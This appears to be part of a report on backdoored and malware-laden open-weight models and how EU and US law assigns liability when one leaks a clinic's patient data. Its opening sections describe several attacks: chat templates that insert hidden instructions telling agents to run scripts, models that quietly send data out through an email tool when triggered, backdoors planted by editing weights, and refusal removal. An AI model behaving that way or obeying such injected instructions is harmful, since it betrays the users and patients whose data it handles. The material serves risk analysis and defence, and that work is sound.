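*GGUF LLM Models with Hidden Malware on Hugging Face Reached 2400+ Victims* (Düzgün, 2026) describes a scan of all 3,273,389 public model repositories on Hugging Face on 26 November 2026. The scan covered GGUF, a format that people often use to run models on their own computers, and found five malicious models from two uploaders. A day later, all five were still online, with 2,428 downloads in total. The number of people affected may be lower, because one person can download a model several times.

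One uploader, Mir2k, hid a program for controlling Windows computers remotely at the end of two model files, in a part that model-loading software doesn't read. Days later, Mir2k changed the models' chat templates. A chat template is a short program in the model file that arranges a conversation into the text the model reads, and it can add text that the user never sees. The new templates added an instruction to begin every answer with a command that would start the hidden program if the user ran it.

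When a user's message contains a trigger phrase, the other uploader's templates insert a fake system instruction telling an agent to download and run a script. This works much like a backdoor in the weights, but the weights are unaltered. Anyone who opens the template can read the instruction, and replacing the template removes it. Pillar Security's *from discovery to large scale validation* reports laboratory tests of the same technique on eighteen models.

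Malware of this kind could be worse for a clinic's patients than a backdoor in the weights, because someone who controls the clinic's computer can copy every letter on it, including letters that were never given to a model.

### No confirmed leak through weights

There is no publicly confirmed case of a backdoor in a model's weights leaking personal data from real users. *You Can't Reverse Engineer Your Way Out of the AI Supply Chain*, published in July 2026 by the software security company Semgrep, says there is no public evidence that anyone has deliberately poisoned a widely used open model, but also that nobody has a reliable way to find out whether this has happened.

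The lack of reports is limited evidence that such leaks haven't happened, because most would leave little trace. Even when an agent's log shows an upload, the public learns of the leak only if the victim traces it to the model's weights and publishes the finding.

Suppose that fifty such leaks had happened, and that each had a 1% chance of being noticed, traced and made public. If the chances are independent, the probability of no public report at all is

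$$(1-0.01)^{50}\approx 0.61$$

Both numbers are invented, but they show that dozens of leaks could have gone unreported, though there may also have been none. Criminals have easier options, and the two uploaders that Düzgün found used templates and ordinary malware although they could have fine-tuned the models. This is some evidence that criminals do not yet favour backdoors in weights.

No one knows how common these backdoors are. Düzgün's five models amount to about one repository in 650,000, but the scan didn't test what any model's weights do, so that figure can't replace the rate of one in 10,000 assumed in the earlier example about false alarms.

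### Demonstrations in 2026

In July 2026, Katie Paxton-Fear taught an open-weight model to write vulnerable code in about an hour and for less than $100. She is a security lecturer at Manchester Metropolitan University and also works for Semgrep (TechNews, *AI 投毒成本低到嚇人*, 2026). According to *Доверяете коду от искусственного интеллекта?* (Antipov, 2026), she first trained the model to use a different coding style, which it kept even when told explicitly to return to the old one. She then needed only ten training examples to make it regularly write code that could let an attacker run commands remotely. The model also did this on subjects outside its training examples, and larger models were easier to alter than small ones.

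Ten is far fewer than the 750 poisoned examples that the agents in *SilentCall* needed. This is probably because Paxton-Fear's model seems to have written vulnerable code in general, so it didn't have to learn when to behave normally. A careful reviewer might have noticed the problem after reading a few of its programs. Antipov gives no attack success rate, so the result is hard to compare with those of the academic experiments. The low price is still believable, since training on so few examples takes very little computing.

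A demonstration by David Kaplan of the security company Origin comes closer to a privacy leak. According to Antipov, Kaplan's model behaved normally until it worked on drug development, when it quietly sent information out through an email tool. *The Mole in the Model* (Kaplan, 2026) mainly addresses firms that run Chinese open-weight models on their own computers to keep their data away from servers they distrust. Kaplan points out that these firms treat the network as the threat, although the model runs inside an agent with tools that can send data out.

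AISLE's *The Model That Fixes Your Code Might Hack the Linux Kernel* describes a similar trigger. Its author used a single adapter to plant a backdoor in each of five open-weight models. When asked to modify the Linux kernel, the core of a widely used operating system, the models added a potentially malicious change every time. They behaved normally on every other task tested.

By November, an attacker no longer needed to know how to train a model. In *AI Agents Plant Hidden Backdoors in Vision Models by Editing Weights Directly*, Faisal (2026) reports that researchers at Purdue and Stony Brook gave two of Anthropic's Claude models a plain description of a backdoor. The Claude models planted it in several models that read images and text by editing as little as 0.0003% of the weights. Each backdoor cost less than $30, and success rates reached 100%. Some of the altered models are meant for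 reading text in images, and a clinic might use such a model to process scanned letters.

### A backdoor in a model's memory component

Some recent models contain large tables of learned values, which let them store more without much extra computation. These tables are part of the model and have nothing to do with the notes an agent keeps about its users. In Engram, a design by the Chinese company DeepSeek, the last few tokens determine which rows the model looks up. If $e_t$ stands for the values it retrieves at token t, the memory contributes roughly

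$$v_t=\alpha_t\,W_o\,e_t$$

to the rest of the computation. The weights $W_o$ convert the retrieved values into a usable form, and the gate $\alpha_t$, a number between 0 and 1, sets how much they count.

This design suits a backdoor well because a given phrase always retrieves the same rows. In *BADENGRAM*, Fogel, Cohen and colleagues (2026) changed only the weights in the memory component. In a small test model that chose between five tools, the trigger produced the attacker's choice 96.6% of the time, compared with 0.1% for matching inputs without the trigger. When the researchers closed the gates, the success rate fell to 0.32% or less, which shows that the backdoor worked through the memory.

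They also tried a large released model, Qwen3.8-Flash-Next, leaving the table unchanged and modifying only the weights that process the retrieved values, 0.019% of the model's parameters. With the trigger, the model gave harmful answers to 47.8% of the requests in one standard test and 64.0% in another, compared with 0.9% and 0.0% without it. This backdoor was much weaker than the one in the small model, and it removed refusals rather than leaking data, so whether a memory component could be used to reliably leak data is an open question.

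Anyone who checks a download against the original by comparing only the ordinary weights would find no difference. A hash of all the Qwen files would reveal the change, because the memory is stored in the same files as the weights. But Engram's designers propose distributing the memory separately, and then somebody could replace it without changing the main file. Fogel and colleagues provide a program that checks the memory before the model loads.

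### Models with the safety training removed

Harabor and colleagues report that more than 9,000 models on Hugging Face have "abliterated" in their names. The term means that someone has removed the direction in the model's activations that leads it to refuse requests. Individuals uploaded most of these models, and some have been downloaded millions of times. Researchers use some for safety testing.

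People can have harmless reasons for downloading uncensored models, but these models are a good place to hide a backdoor. Their weights are supposed to differ from the original's, so a difference doesn't prove that someone has planted one. The usual precaution of using only the official release doesn't help someone who wants the altered version. Mir2k's two models were also advertised as uncensored.

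The original publisher can do little about such copies. Saad Hossain, who led a study of attempts to make open models resist tampering, says in the University of Waterloo's *Major security weaknesses found in leading open AI models* that current defences don't seem strong enough to guarantee a released model's safety once others can modify it.

### What Hugging Face checks and shows

Hugging Face runs uploaded files through an antivirus program, lists the functions that files in the older formats would call, and looks for passwords and keys that uploaders have left in by mistake. It also displays results from outside security companies. A file can pass all of these checks and still have a backdoor in its weights.

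The company's terms make users responsible for what they upload, and its content rules forbid malicious code. Anyone can report a model, and the company can disable or delete it. Deletion stops new downloads but doesn't remove the copies people already have. In *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026) describe the spread of open-weight models as irreversible and list monitoring what happens to them afterwards as an unsolved problem.

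A model's page can show a family tree that links the model to its base model and to later fine-tunes, adapters and compressed copies. Uploaders enter this information themselves, and they can leave the base model out or name the wrong one. The page also keeps a history of changes to the files, which is more reliable. The history would show, for example, that somebody rewrote a chat template after publication, but it can't show what data the fine-tuner used.

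People in the industry disagree about how much this matters. Semgrep argues that having the weights doesn't let anyone predict a model's behaviour the way an expert can predict a program's by taking it apart. flyingpenguin's *Why Semgrep Is Wrong About Open Weights* replies that every method of detecting backdoors needs access to the model, and that open weights make independent audits possible. It adds that a hostile fine-tune is a new file with a new hash, so users who stay with the signed official release are safe from it. That is true, but it doesn't help a clinic that needs a fine-tuned summariser.

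### The hosting exemption in the EU

It may seem unfair to make a hub pay for a leak if it couldn't have recognised the backdoor, and EU law largely protects companies that store other people's material from such liability. Under Article 6 of the Digital Services Act, a host is not liable for illegal content that a user uploaded if it doesn't actually know about it. Where someone claims damages, the host must also be unaware of facts that make the illegality apparent. Once it knows, it must promptly remove the content or block access to it.

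The EU Digital Services Act's liability exemption for hosts fits model weights reasonably well, since an uploader provides the file and the hub stores it. The Act defines illegal content as information that breaks EU or national law, either in itself or in relation to an activity. This isn't limited to text and pictures, so a model built to steal patients' details would presumably qualify. A host doesn't lose the exemption by scanning files voluntarily and in good faith, and the Act forbids governments to impose a general duty on hosts to monitor what they store.

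The argument against exempting a hub from liability is that it does more than store files. In *L'Oréal v eBay* (2011), the EU Court of Justice held that a marketplace can lose the exemption if it plays an active role, for example by helping sellers promote their offers. In *YouTube and Cyando* (2021), it held that automatic indexing, search and recommendations don't by themselves give a platform the knowledge that removes the exemption. A hub can therefore probably list popular models without losing it. Its position is weaker if it runs the summariser on its own servers for paying customers, because it is no longer just storing someone else's file.

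A hub's liability will depend heavily on what counts as knowledge of a backdoor. A report gives the hub that knowledge only if a careful host could see the illegality from it without a detailed legal examination. A high score from a scanner would hardly be enough, since most such alarms are probably false. A report with a working trigger and a log of the data being sent out would be much more likely to be enough, as would a report about one of Düzgün's five models, where the malicious instruction can be read directly.

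### *Russmedia* and personal data in weights

The exemption may not help a hub that is itself responsible for personal data. In *Russmedia* (case C-492/23), decided on 2 December 2025, an unknown person had posted an advertisement on a Romanian marketplace, falsely presenting a woman as offering sexual services and including her photographs and phone number. The marketplace removed it within an hour of her complaint, but other sites had already copied it.

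The Court of Justice held that the marketplace was a controller, meaning that it helped decide why and how the data in the advertisement were processed. It had published the advertisement for its own commercial purposes, and its terms gave it wide rights to use and pass on what users posted. It therefore should have identified advertisements containing sensitive data before publishing them, and refused them unless the advertiser was the person concerned or had that person's explicit consent or another legal ground. The Court also held that the hosting exemption in the E-Commerce Directive did not release the marketplace from these duties. The Digital Services Act replaced that exemption with a very similar one and does not affect data protection law, so the same reasoning very likely applies to the new exemption.

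The judgment seems to be of little help to the clinic's own patients. The hub distributed the summariser, but the letters stayed on the clinic's computer until the summariser leaked them, and the hub did not help decide how the clinic used the letters.

The patients whose letters the fine-tuner used for training have a better argument. If the model has memorised their letters and outsiders can extract them, the weights themselves may contain personal data, and the hub publishes those weights. Like the Romanian marketplace, a hub organises what users upload and may earn money from the traffic. If its terms also give it broad rights over the files, it resembles the marketplace even more closely.

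However, a hub can't find a patient's name by reading the billions of numbers in a model, whereas a marketplace can read an advertisement before publishing it. Data protection law requires appropriate measures, and a duty to find every memorised record before publication would be impossible to fulfil. A court could still expect hubs to do less than that, such as asking uploaders whether they trained on health records and refusing models whose descriptions say so without giving a legal basis. It is hard to predict whether the Court of Justice would extend *Russmedia* even that far, because the judgment concerns a text that people could read.

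### Section 230 in the United States

American law protects hosts more strongly. Section 230 of the Communications Act forbids treating the provider of an online service as the publisher or speaker of information that someone else provided. A claim that the hub should have checked the summariser or taken it down treats the hub as a publisher, because deciding what to carry is a publisher's role.

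The closest precedents concern apps. In *Diep v. Apple* (2024), users had downloaded a fake cryptocurrency wallet from Apple's App Store and lost their money. A federal appeals court held that section 230 barred the claims that treated Apple as the app's publisher, but not those based on Apple's own statements about the store's safety, which failed for other reasons. Section 230 would probably also protect a hub that only hosts a backdoored model, but a hub that had labelled the model safe could face a claim over the label.

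A patient's lawyer could argue that a model is a product and that the harm comes from what it does, whatever information the file contains. In *Erie Insurance v. Amazon* (2019), which involved a headlamp that had started a fire, another appeals court held that section 230 doesn't cover claims about the sale of a defective product. Amazon won anyway because it wasn't the seller. The comparison is weak for a free download, and a file of numbers looks more like information than a headlamp does. It would be stronger if the hub charged for the model. It would also be stronger if the hub had helped to build the model, since section 230 covers only information that others provide. Section 230 doesn't protect against federal criminal prosecution either.

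The two systems differ most after someone reports a backdoor. In the EU, a hub that ignored a well-documented report would lose its exemption. In the United States, courts have followed *Zeran v. America Online* (1997) in protecting hosts even after a complaint, so a hub could leave the summariser online and still have a good defence against the patients' claims.

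## A leak at a clinic under European data protection law

Patients whose details leak will probably turn to the clinic before the hub, because they know the clinic and it gave their letters to the model. If the clinic is in the EU, the European Parliament and Council's *General Data Protection Regulation* (2016), or GDPR, sets out most of its duties to them. The regulation covers the processing of personal data, which includes practically anything an organisation does with the data, from collecting and storing to sending. Article 9 gives health data extra protection by forbidding their processing unless an exception applies, such as the one for medical care.

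### Who is a controller

A controller decides why and how to process personal data, and a processor handles the data on its behalf, as a company does when it hosts a clinic's patient records. Organisations that decide together are joint controllers. Article 26 requires them to agree on who does what, but patients can exercise their rights against any of the controllers.

The clinic is the controller of its patients' letters in all three variants of the example, because it decided to summarise them and chose the software and who receives the summaries. It is still the controller even though the software also did something it didn't know about. If not knowing how a tool works were enough to escape the role, organisations would have a reason to learn as little as possible about their software.

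An honest fine-tuner that only gives the clinic a copy of the summariser is not the clinic's processor, because it never handles the clinic's letters. It would be a processor if it ran the summariser on its own servers for the clinic. Article 28 would then require a contract, and the clinic could use only a firm that offered sufficient guarantees of security. A processor that used the letters for its own purposes would count as a controller for that use.

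Whoever plants a backdoor to steal the letters becomes the controller of the data it collects, since nobody else decides why or how to collect it. Training the backdoor into the weights doesn't involve the clinic's data, so the processing starts when the summariser first encodes a patient's details. The attacker may be a controller even without reading those details. In the *Jehovah's Witnesses* case (C-25/17, 2018), the EU Court of Justice held that a religious community could be a joint controller of notes its members took while preaching door to door, even without access to the notes. An attacker who builds a leak into a model has more control over the processing than that community had.

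The clinic is probably not a joint controller of the theft. It neither knew about the backdoor nor gained from it, so it can hardly have decided anything about the theft. One could argue otherwise from *Fashion ID* (C-40/17, 2019), in which the Court held that an online shop was a joint controller with Facebook because the shop's "Like" button sent visitors' data to Facebook. But the shop had knowingly installed the button and benefited from it. The clinic's responsibility for the leak comes from its duty to keep the letters secure.

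The table shows each party's role towards the clinic's own patients if the clinic runs the model itself.

| Party | Publisher variant | Fine-tuner variant | Poisoned-data variant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clinic | Controller of the letters | Controller of the letters | Controller of the letters |
| Publisher | Controller of what it collects | No role | No role |
| Fine-tuner | No role | Controller of what it collects | No role |
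| Outsider who poisoned the data | Not involved | Not involved | Controller of what they collect |

The GDPR places its duties on controllers and processors, and a publisher that never receives the patients' letters is neither. One of its recitals says product makers should be encouraged to take data protection into account, but recitals don't create duties. A publisher or fine-tuner that carelessly passes on someone else's backdoor may therefore owe the clinic's patients nothing under the GDPR, though the AI Act and product liability law may still apply. The publisher and the fine-tuner are still controllers of any personal data in their own training sets.

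The GDPR may not apply even to a thief who steals the data, if the thief is outside the EU. Under Article 3, it generally applies to a controller outside the EU only if its processing relates to offering goods or services to people in the EU, or to monitoring their behaviour there. Someone who steals a batch of letters isn't offering the patients goods or services, and a single theft is hardly monitoring. The clinic could then be the only party the patients can pursue under the GDPR.

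### When the model itself contains patients' data

The people whose letters the fine-tuner trained on are in a different position, because the summariser's weights may contain their data. The European Data Protection Board, which brings together the national data protection authorities, addressed this problem at Ireland's request in *Opinion 28/2024 on certain data protection aspects* (2024). Under the opinion, a model trained on personal data counts as anonymous only if the likelihood of obtaining anyone's data from it, whether directly from the weights or through queries, is insignificant. Authorities have to consider every means that the controller or another person is reasonably likely to use, taking into account cost and the technology available. They may expect more testing of a model that anyone can download than of one that only employees can reach.

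A summariser on a public hub would have trouble passing this test if its training loss included the letters. Zhang and colleagues extracted some training queries in full even without a backdoor, and many more when the base model had one. The fine-tuner may not know about such a backdoor, but the test also covers what other people can do, including the publisher who planted it. A fine-tuner could therefore be honestly mistaken in believing that its model is anonymous. The EDPB warns that passing tests against well-known attacks is evidence only that a model resists those attacks.

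If the weights do contain personal data, the clinic processes strangers' data whenever it runs the summariser. The EDPB expects a deployer to make an appropriate assessment of whether the developer processed the training data unlawfully. This assessment should consider where the data came from, including whether they came from a data breach, and whether an authority or court has found an infringement. It should be more thorough when the model puts the people in the training data at greater risk. Mondaq's *Data protection and training AI models* takes this to mean that a deployer may be unable to meet its own obligations if a supplier developed the model unlawfully.

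The clinic should therefore ask the fine-tuner which hospitals supplied the letters and on what legal basis. It should also ask because an authority that finds the training unlawful can, in a serious case, order the whole model deleted.

Answering these questions wouldn't reveal a backdoor. The assessment the EDPB describes covers only whether the training was lawful, and a fine-tuner can obtain every letter lawfully and still release a model that leaks. The opinion also doesn't cover the special rules on health data or the duty of data protection by design, so a clinic can't treat it as a complete checklist. Any duty to look for hidden behaviour has to come from the rules on security.

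### Security suited to the risk

Article 5 requires a controller to keep personal data appropriately secure and to be able to show that it does. Article 25 requires it to build data protection into its systems from the start and, by default, to process only the data it needs for each purpose. Article 32 requires security that suits the risk, considering the state of the art, the cost and the nature of the processing, and mentions regular testing as one possible measure. If the clinic processes health data on a large scale, Article 35 also requires it to assess the likely effects on patients before the processing starts.

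None of these articles specifies how much security is enough. The Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) considered that question after an attack on Bulgaria's tax authority, in which criminals published the data of more than six million people. Several hundred of those people sued. One woman asked for 1,000 leva, about €510, because she feared someone might misuse her data, or even blackmail or kidnap her. A court in Sofia dismissed her claim, partly because she hadn't proved that the authority's security was inadequate. In *VB v Natsionalna agentsia za prihodite* (2023), case C-340/21, the CJEU answered the questions that Bulgaria's Supreme Administrative Court raised on her appeal.

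A successful attack does not by itself prove that the victim's security was inadequate. The CJEU reasoned that the GDPR sets up a system for managing risks rather than eliminating them. If every breach were proof of inadequate security, it would also be pointless to let controllers show that they took proper care.

National courts must instead examine the security measures in two stages. They first identify the risks of the particular processing, including how likely and how severe a breach would be, and then decide whether the measures suited those risks. They have to look at what the controller did and how well it worked, so a written policy is not enough. A breach at the clinic would be severe because the letters contain diagnoses, but its likelihood is much harder to judge because there is no publicly confirmed leak of this kind.

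The controller has to prove that its security was appropriate. This matters to the patients because they can't inspect the model or the clinic's logs. The clinic would need records of its checks and of the data it let the model read. An expert's report can help, but a court must not treat it as conclusive or demand one in every case. If an independent authority has recently reviewed the clinic's measures, the court may not need an expert's report.

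### What reasonable checking means when scanners fail

Suppose the clinic downloaded the summariser from a reputable hub and tested it on some invented letters but never scanned it for backdoors, and the summariser then leaked personal information.

On a lenient view, the clinic did nothing wrong, because Article 32 takes account of the state of the art and no existing scanner reliably finds a backdoor that leaks data on a common medical topic. Mondaq's *EU Court of Justice confirms GDPR security measures can be appropriate* supports this lenient reading of the Bulgarian judgment, under which an organisation is liable for a breach only if it failed to take appropriate measures.

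The article also allows for cost, and a rough calculation supports the lenient view. Let p be the chance that the model has a backdoor that leaks data, d the chance that a scan finds it, n the number of patients and h the average harm to each. The harm that a scan can be expected to prevent is

$$p\times d\times n\times h$$

The earlier assumptions were one backdoor in 10,000 models and a 10% detection rate for leaks. If the clinic has 5,000 patients and the harm to each is €500, a rough figure based on the Bulgarian claim, the scan prevents an expected €25 of harm, less than the cost of an hour of a specialist's time. For a hospital group with a million patients, the figure is €5,000, so a scan might well be worthwhile. All of these inputs are guesses, and €500 may be far too little for someone whose psychiatric history becomes public. Courts don't have to use such a formula, but it shows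 why skipping the scan could be reasonable for a clinic and careless for a hospital group.

The strict view holds the clinic responsible because it chose to give medical letters to a model it had no way of verifying. The CJEU wrote that controllers must try to avoid breaches "in so far as it is at all possible", and that the burden of proof should encourage them to do everything in their power. On this view, the poor quality of backdoor scanners is no excuse, because the clinic could have given the model less data, kept it away from the internet or used no model at all. If courts accepted "nobody could have known" as a defence, patients would bear the risk of a technology they hadn't chosen.

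The lenient view seems right about scanning, and the strict view seems right about how much the model can read and send. The two-stage test applies to the processing as a whole, so if experts agree that scanners miss most leaks, the clinic has to include that in its risk assessment and should set stronger limits elsewhere. For instance, removing unneeded details from a letter also protects those details if someone sends the summary to the wrong address, so the clinic can justify removing them even if backdoors are extremely rare.

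This standard would be fairly demanding for an assistant with patients' records and a search tool. A list of permitted destinations and an independent network log are ordinary precautions, and a clinic would struggle to defend letting the assistant contact any server. The summariser is a harder case. If it concealed a detail that didn't belong in the summary, the clinic should have removed that detail first, since Article 25 requires it to process only what each purpose needs. If it concealed a detail that the summary needed, such as the diagnosis, the clinic may have had no reasonable way to prevent the leak. A court could accept that the clinic had good reason not to reword every summary, because rewording might change a dose.

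What counts as reasonable will also change. Meier and colleagues published their work on hidden text in 2025, so a clinic could hardly have planned for that attack in 2023. Article 24 requires controllers to review their measures and update them where necessary. If a cheap, reliable scanner for leaks becomes available, a clinic that doesn't use one will have a much weaker defence.

### Telling the authority and the patients

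Under Article 33, the clinic must report a personal data breach to its data protection authority without undue delay and, where feasible, within 72 hours of becoming aware of it, unless the breach is unlikely to put anyone at risk. Article 34 also requires the clinic to tell the patients if the risk to them is high, as it nearly always would be if named people's diagnoses had leaked. The clinic doesn't have to tell them if unauthorised people can't read the data, for example because the clinic encrypted it. This exception doesn't cover data hidden as a code in a summary, because the attacker can read the code.

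It may be hard to say when the 72 hours start. EDPB guidelines treat a controller as aware once it is reasonably certain that an incident has compromised personal data. A scanner alarm doesn't provide that certainty, since nearly all such alarms could be false, but the clinic would have to investigate it promptly. The 72 hours would almost certainly start if the clinic found a log entry of a patient's details going to an unknown server. With the summariser, they would probably start when an expert first decoded a real summary. The clinic might not yet know how many patients the leak affected, but Article 33 lets it send the details in stages.

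The GDPR requires a processor to tell the controller about a breach without undue delay. An honest fine-tuner is not the clinic's processor, so the GDPR doesn't oblige it to warn the clinic if it discovers poisoned examples in its training letters. A clinic that has a contract with the fine-tuner should include a duty to warn in it, but people who download a free model from a hub usually accept a standard licence and never speak to the fine-tuner.

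The EU may soon relax the reporting rules. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed amendments known as the digital omnibus. The Council, which represents the member states' governments, agreed its negotiating position on 21 October 2026. According to *Daten-Omnibus* (Cornelißen, 2026), the Council wants controllers to report a breach to the authority only if it is likely to put people at high risk, and to have 96 hours to do so. *Unpacking the EU Digital Simplification Omnibus* reports that in February the EDPB and the European Data Protection Supervisor had supported a higher threshold and a longer deadline.

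None of this is law yet. Negotiations can't begin until the European Parliament has its own position, which Cornelißen says is likely in February 2027 (Rijo, 2026, *EU Council agrees 4-month cookie re-ask wait for Digital Omnibus talks*). The 72-hour rule still applies (Diario Sabemos, 2026, *Bruselas quiere simplificar el RGPD*).

For a confirmed leak of patients' letters, the change would give the clinic little more than an extra day to report. It would matter more in doubtful cases, such as when the clinic finds a working code in its summaries but no sign that an attacker has received any of them. Today the clinic would probably have to report this, because it couldn't say that a risk was unlikely. Under the Council's version, it might decide that the risk wasn't high and not report it. Authorities would then hear about fewer backdoored models early enough to warn other clinics that use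 the same file.

### Compensation and the clinic's defence

A patient can get compensation under Article 82 only if an infringement of the GDPR caused them damage. The damage can be purely emotional and need not be serious. In the Bulgarian case, the CJEU held that fear of future misuse can count as damage, provided the national court finds the fear well founded in the circumstances.

In *MediaMarktSaturn* (C-687/21, 2024), a shop gave a customer's documents to the wrong person and recovered them within half an hour. The Court held that a purely hypothetical risk of misuse does not justify compensation if the other person never learned what the documents contained. A patient whose diagnosis appears in a log of data sent to an unknown server could easily show more than a hypothetical risk. This would be harder for a patient whose details the model hid in a letter to a family doctor who did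 not know they were there. That patient would need some evidence that an attacker could have obtained the letter, and a leak of this kind leaves very little.

If the clinic infringed the GDPR, it escapes liability only by proving that it is "not in any way responsible" for the event that caused the damage. It can't simply blame the person who planted the backdoor. SCL's *Advocate General says that unlawful access to personal data by third parties* (2023) describes the Advocate General's recommended approach as liability for presumed fault. The Court took a similar approach a week after the Bulgarian judgment, holding in *Krankenversicherung Nordrhein* (C-667/21) that liability requires fault but that the controller has to disprove it.

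The clinic can also defend itself by showing that its failing made no difference. Suppose a court decides that it should have scanned the model, but the best scanner finds only 10% of such backdoors. A scan would then have had a 90% chance of missing this one. National law decides whether that is enough proof, and a judge might reasonably demand more because the Court reads the defence narrowly. The argument wouldn't work for a clinic that let its assistant contact any server, because a list of permitted destinations would normally have blocked the upload.

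An authority can also fine the clinic up to €10 million or 2% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, for breaking the rules on security or notification. The authority must prove that the clinic acted intentionally or negligently, as Bristows' *A busy CJEU* explains in its summary of *Deutsche Wohnen* (C-807/21). A clinic without the records to prove it took care could therefore have to compensate its patients but avoid a fine if the authority couldn't prove negligence.

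When several controllers are involved in the same processing and each is responsible for the damage, a patient can claim the whole amount from any one of them. That controller can then recover the others' shares. A clinic that had paid its patients might use this rule against a fine-tuner who planted the backdoor, although the fine-tuner could object that summarising letters and stealing them are not the same processing. The rule gives the clinic no claim against an honest fine-tuner who failed to notice the poisoned examples, because the fine-tuner was never a controller or processor of the clinic's letters. The clinic would instead have to rely on its contract or on laws that apply to product makers.

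## Publishers and fine-tuners under the EU AI Act and product liability law

The GDPR places few duties on a publisher or fine-tuner that never handles the clinic's letters, but other EU laws cover companies that make AI products. The AI Act allows regulators to fine these companies or order them to withdraw a model. Product liability law allows an injured person to claim compensation from a manufacturer without proving that it was careless.

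### Models, systems and the people responsible for them

The AI Act has separate rules for models and systems. The publisher's base model is a general-purpose model, because it can do many different tasks. It becomes part of an AI system when someone adds the software people need to use it, such as a window where a doctor can paste a letter. The provider of a model or system is whoever develops it, or has it developed, and releases it under their own name. The deployer is whoever uses a system in their work. If the clinic downloads only the weights and builds the rest itself, it is probably both provider and deployer of the system.

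The strictest rules apply to high-risk systems, which the Act defines mainly by their purpose.

| Role | Main duties | Start |
|---|---|---|
| Provider of a general-purpose model | Documentation, a copyright policy and a public summary of the training content (Article 53) | 2 August 2025 |
| Provider of a general-purpose model with systemic risk | Also testing, reducing risks, reporting serious incidents and cybersecurity (Article 55) | 2 August 2025 |
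| Provider of a high-risk system | Accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity (Article 15), among others | 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028 |
| Deployer of a high-risk system | Following the instructions, human oversight and keeping logs (Article 26) | The same dates |

The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a regulation of July 2026, postponed rules for high-risk systems that were due to start in 2026 and 2027. The rules now start in December 2027 for listed uses, such as deciding which emergency patients to treat first, and in August 2028 for AI in products that already have their own safety rules, such as medical devices. Systems on the market by the relevant date are generally exempt until someone significantly changes their design.

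The omnibus did not change the dates for general-purpose models. Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has been able to fine providers of these models up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. Publishers of models released before August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply. Article 2 of the Act, as reproduced in Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), covers anyone who places a general-purpose model on the EU market, wherever they are established. Unlike under the GDPR, whether a foreign company is covered doesn't depend on whose data it handles.

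Article 15 comes closest to dealing with backdoors directly. It calls for providers of high-risk systems to prevent, detect and respond to data poisoning and the poisoning of pre-trained components, where appropriate. This would cover a supplier's poisoned letters and a base model with a backdoor.

The clinic's summariser is probably not high-risk, however, because summarising letters isn't one of the listed uses. It might count as a medical device if the fine-tuner sold it as an aid to diagnosis or treatment, and it would then be high-risk if medical device rules required an outside body to assess it. A fine-tuner that describes it as an office tool will probably avoid that classification. If the summariser isn't high-risk, the clinic's main duty under the AI Act would be to support its staff's understanding of AI, and the omnibus weakened that duty.

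The clinic could also take on a provider's duties later if it started using the summariser to rank emergency patients. Under Article 25, anyone who changes the purpose of an ordinary system so that it becomes high-risk becomes its provider. The original provider would then have to help the clinic with documentation, known failure modes and access for testing, unless it had clearly specified that its system must not be turned into a high-risk one.

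Article 25 also requires a written agreement between the provider of a high-risk system and anyone who supplies a model or component for it. Suppliers of openly licensed components are exempt, unless the component is a general-purpose model. The publisher of an open-weight model therefore seems to need an agreement with every company that builds a high-risk system on it, even companies it doesn't know about. Standard terms on the download page may be the only practical way to do this. The omnibus added fines for breaking these duties to cooperate.

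### What the publisher of an open model must do

Article 53 requires the publisher to document the model for the authorities, explain its abilities and limits to companies that build on it, have a copyright policy, and publish a summary of the training content. A publisher that releases its model under a free and open-source licence must still have the policy and publish the summary, but it doesn't have to provide the documentation or the explanation. If it is based outside the EU, it also doesn't need a representative there.

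Many downloadable models don't qualify for this exemption. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) exclude models whose licences forbid commercial use or require a separate licence for services with very many users. The publisher must not charge for access, and asking for personal data generally counts as charging. The publisher must also make public the weights, the architecture and information on how to use the model.

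The exemption for open models exists partly because an open release already makes a model fairly transparent. But the European Commission acknowledges that such a release doesn't necessarily reveal much about the training data. It reveals even less about a backdoor. The compulsory summary of training data wouldn't reveal one either, because a few hundred poisoned examples are too few to show up in a description of trillions of words.

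The open-source exemption doesn't apply to models with systemic risk, which are the most capable models and could cause large-scale harm. The Act presumes a model has systemic risk if its training took more than $10^{25}$ floating-point operations (FLOP), the basic arithmetic steps a computer performs. A model trained on 15 trillion tokens would need about 111 billion parameters to reach that threshold. A clinic's own computer would normally run a much smaller model.

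A publisher of such a model must test it, including with deliberate attacks, and protect it from tampering. It must also report serious incidents. These include breaches of EU rules that protect fundamental rights, so the publisher might have to report a leak of patients' letters through its model. The publisher would therefore have a legal duty to look for dangerous behaviour, though this wouldn't guarantee that the model has no backdoor.

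### The one-third threshold

The Act doesn't specify when changing somebody else's model makes a person the provider of a new one. In its guidelines, the European Commission says a person should become the provider only if the change significantly affects the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. As a rule of thumb, the change must take more than a third of the computation used to train the original.

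For some dense large language models, which use all their parameters to process every token, the guidelines approximate the training computation C from the number of parameters P and the number of training tokens D:

$$C\approx 6\,P\,D$$

The 6 is an approximation. Training takes about two operations per parameter to process each token and about four more to work out how to change the weights. For a dense model with 8 billion parameters trained on 15 trillion tokens, this gives

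$$6\times(8\times10^{9})\times(15\times10^{12})=7.2\times10^{23}\ \text{FLOP}$$

A third of that is $2.4\times10^{23}$. Suppose the fine-tuner trains the model on 5,000 letters of 500 tokens each and goes through them three times, which makes 7.5 million tokens. The fine-tuning then takes

$$6\times(8\times10^{9})\times(7.5\times10^{6})=3.6\times10^{17}\ \text{FLOP}$$

This is about 1/670,000 of the threshold. Both calculations use the same number of parameters, so only the number of tokens matters. The fine-tuner would have to train on more than 5 trillion tokens, or ten billion letters of this length, to become the provider of a new model.

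If a fine-tuner can neither find out nor estimate the base model's training compute, the threshold is a third of $10^{23}$ FLOP, provided the base model has no systemic risk. The example would still fall short of this threshold by a factor of about 93,000.

Much larger attacks also fall far below the threshold. Zhang and Pei used 125,000 triggered examples for each field in which their agent leaked user data. At an assumed 1,000 tokens per example, that is 125 million tokens per field, or 1/40,000 of the threshold. An attacker who plants a backdoor by editing a few weights may need almost no training.

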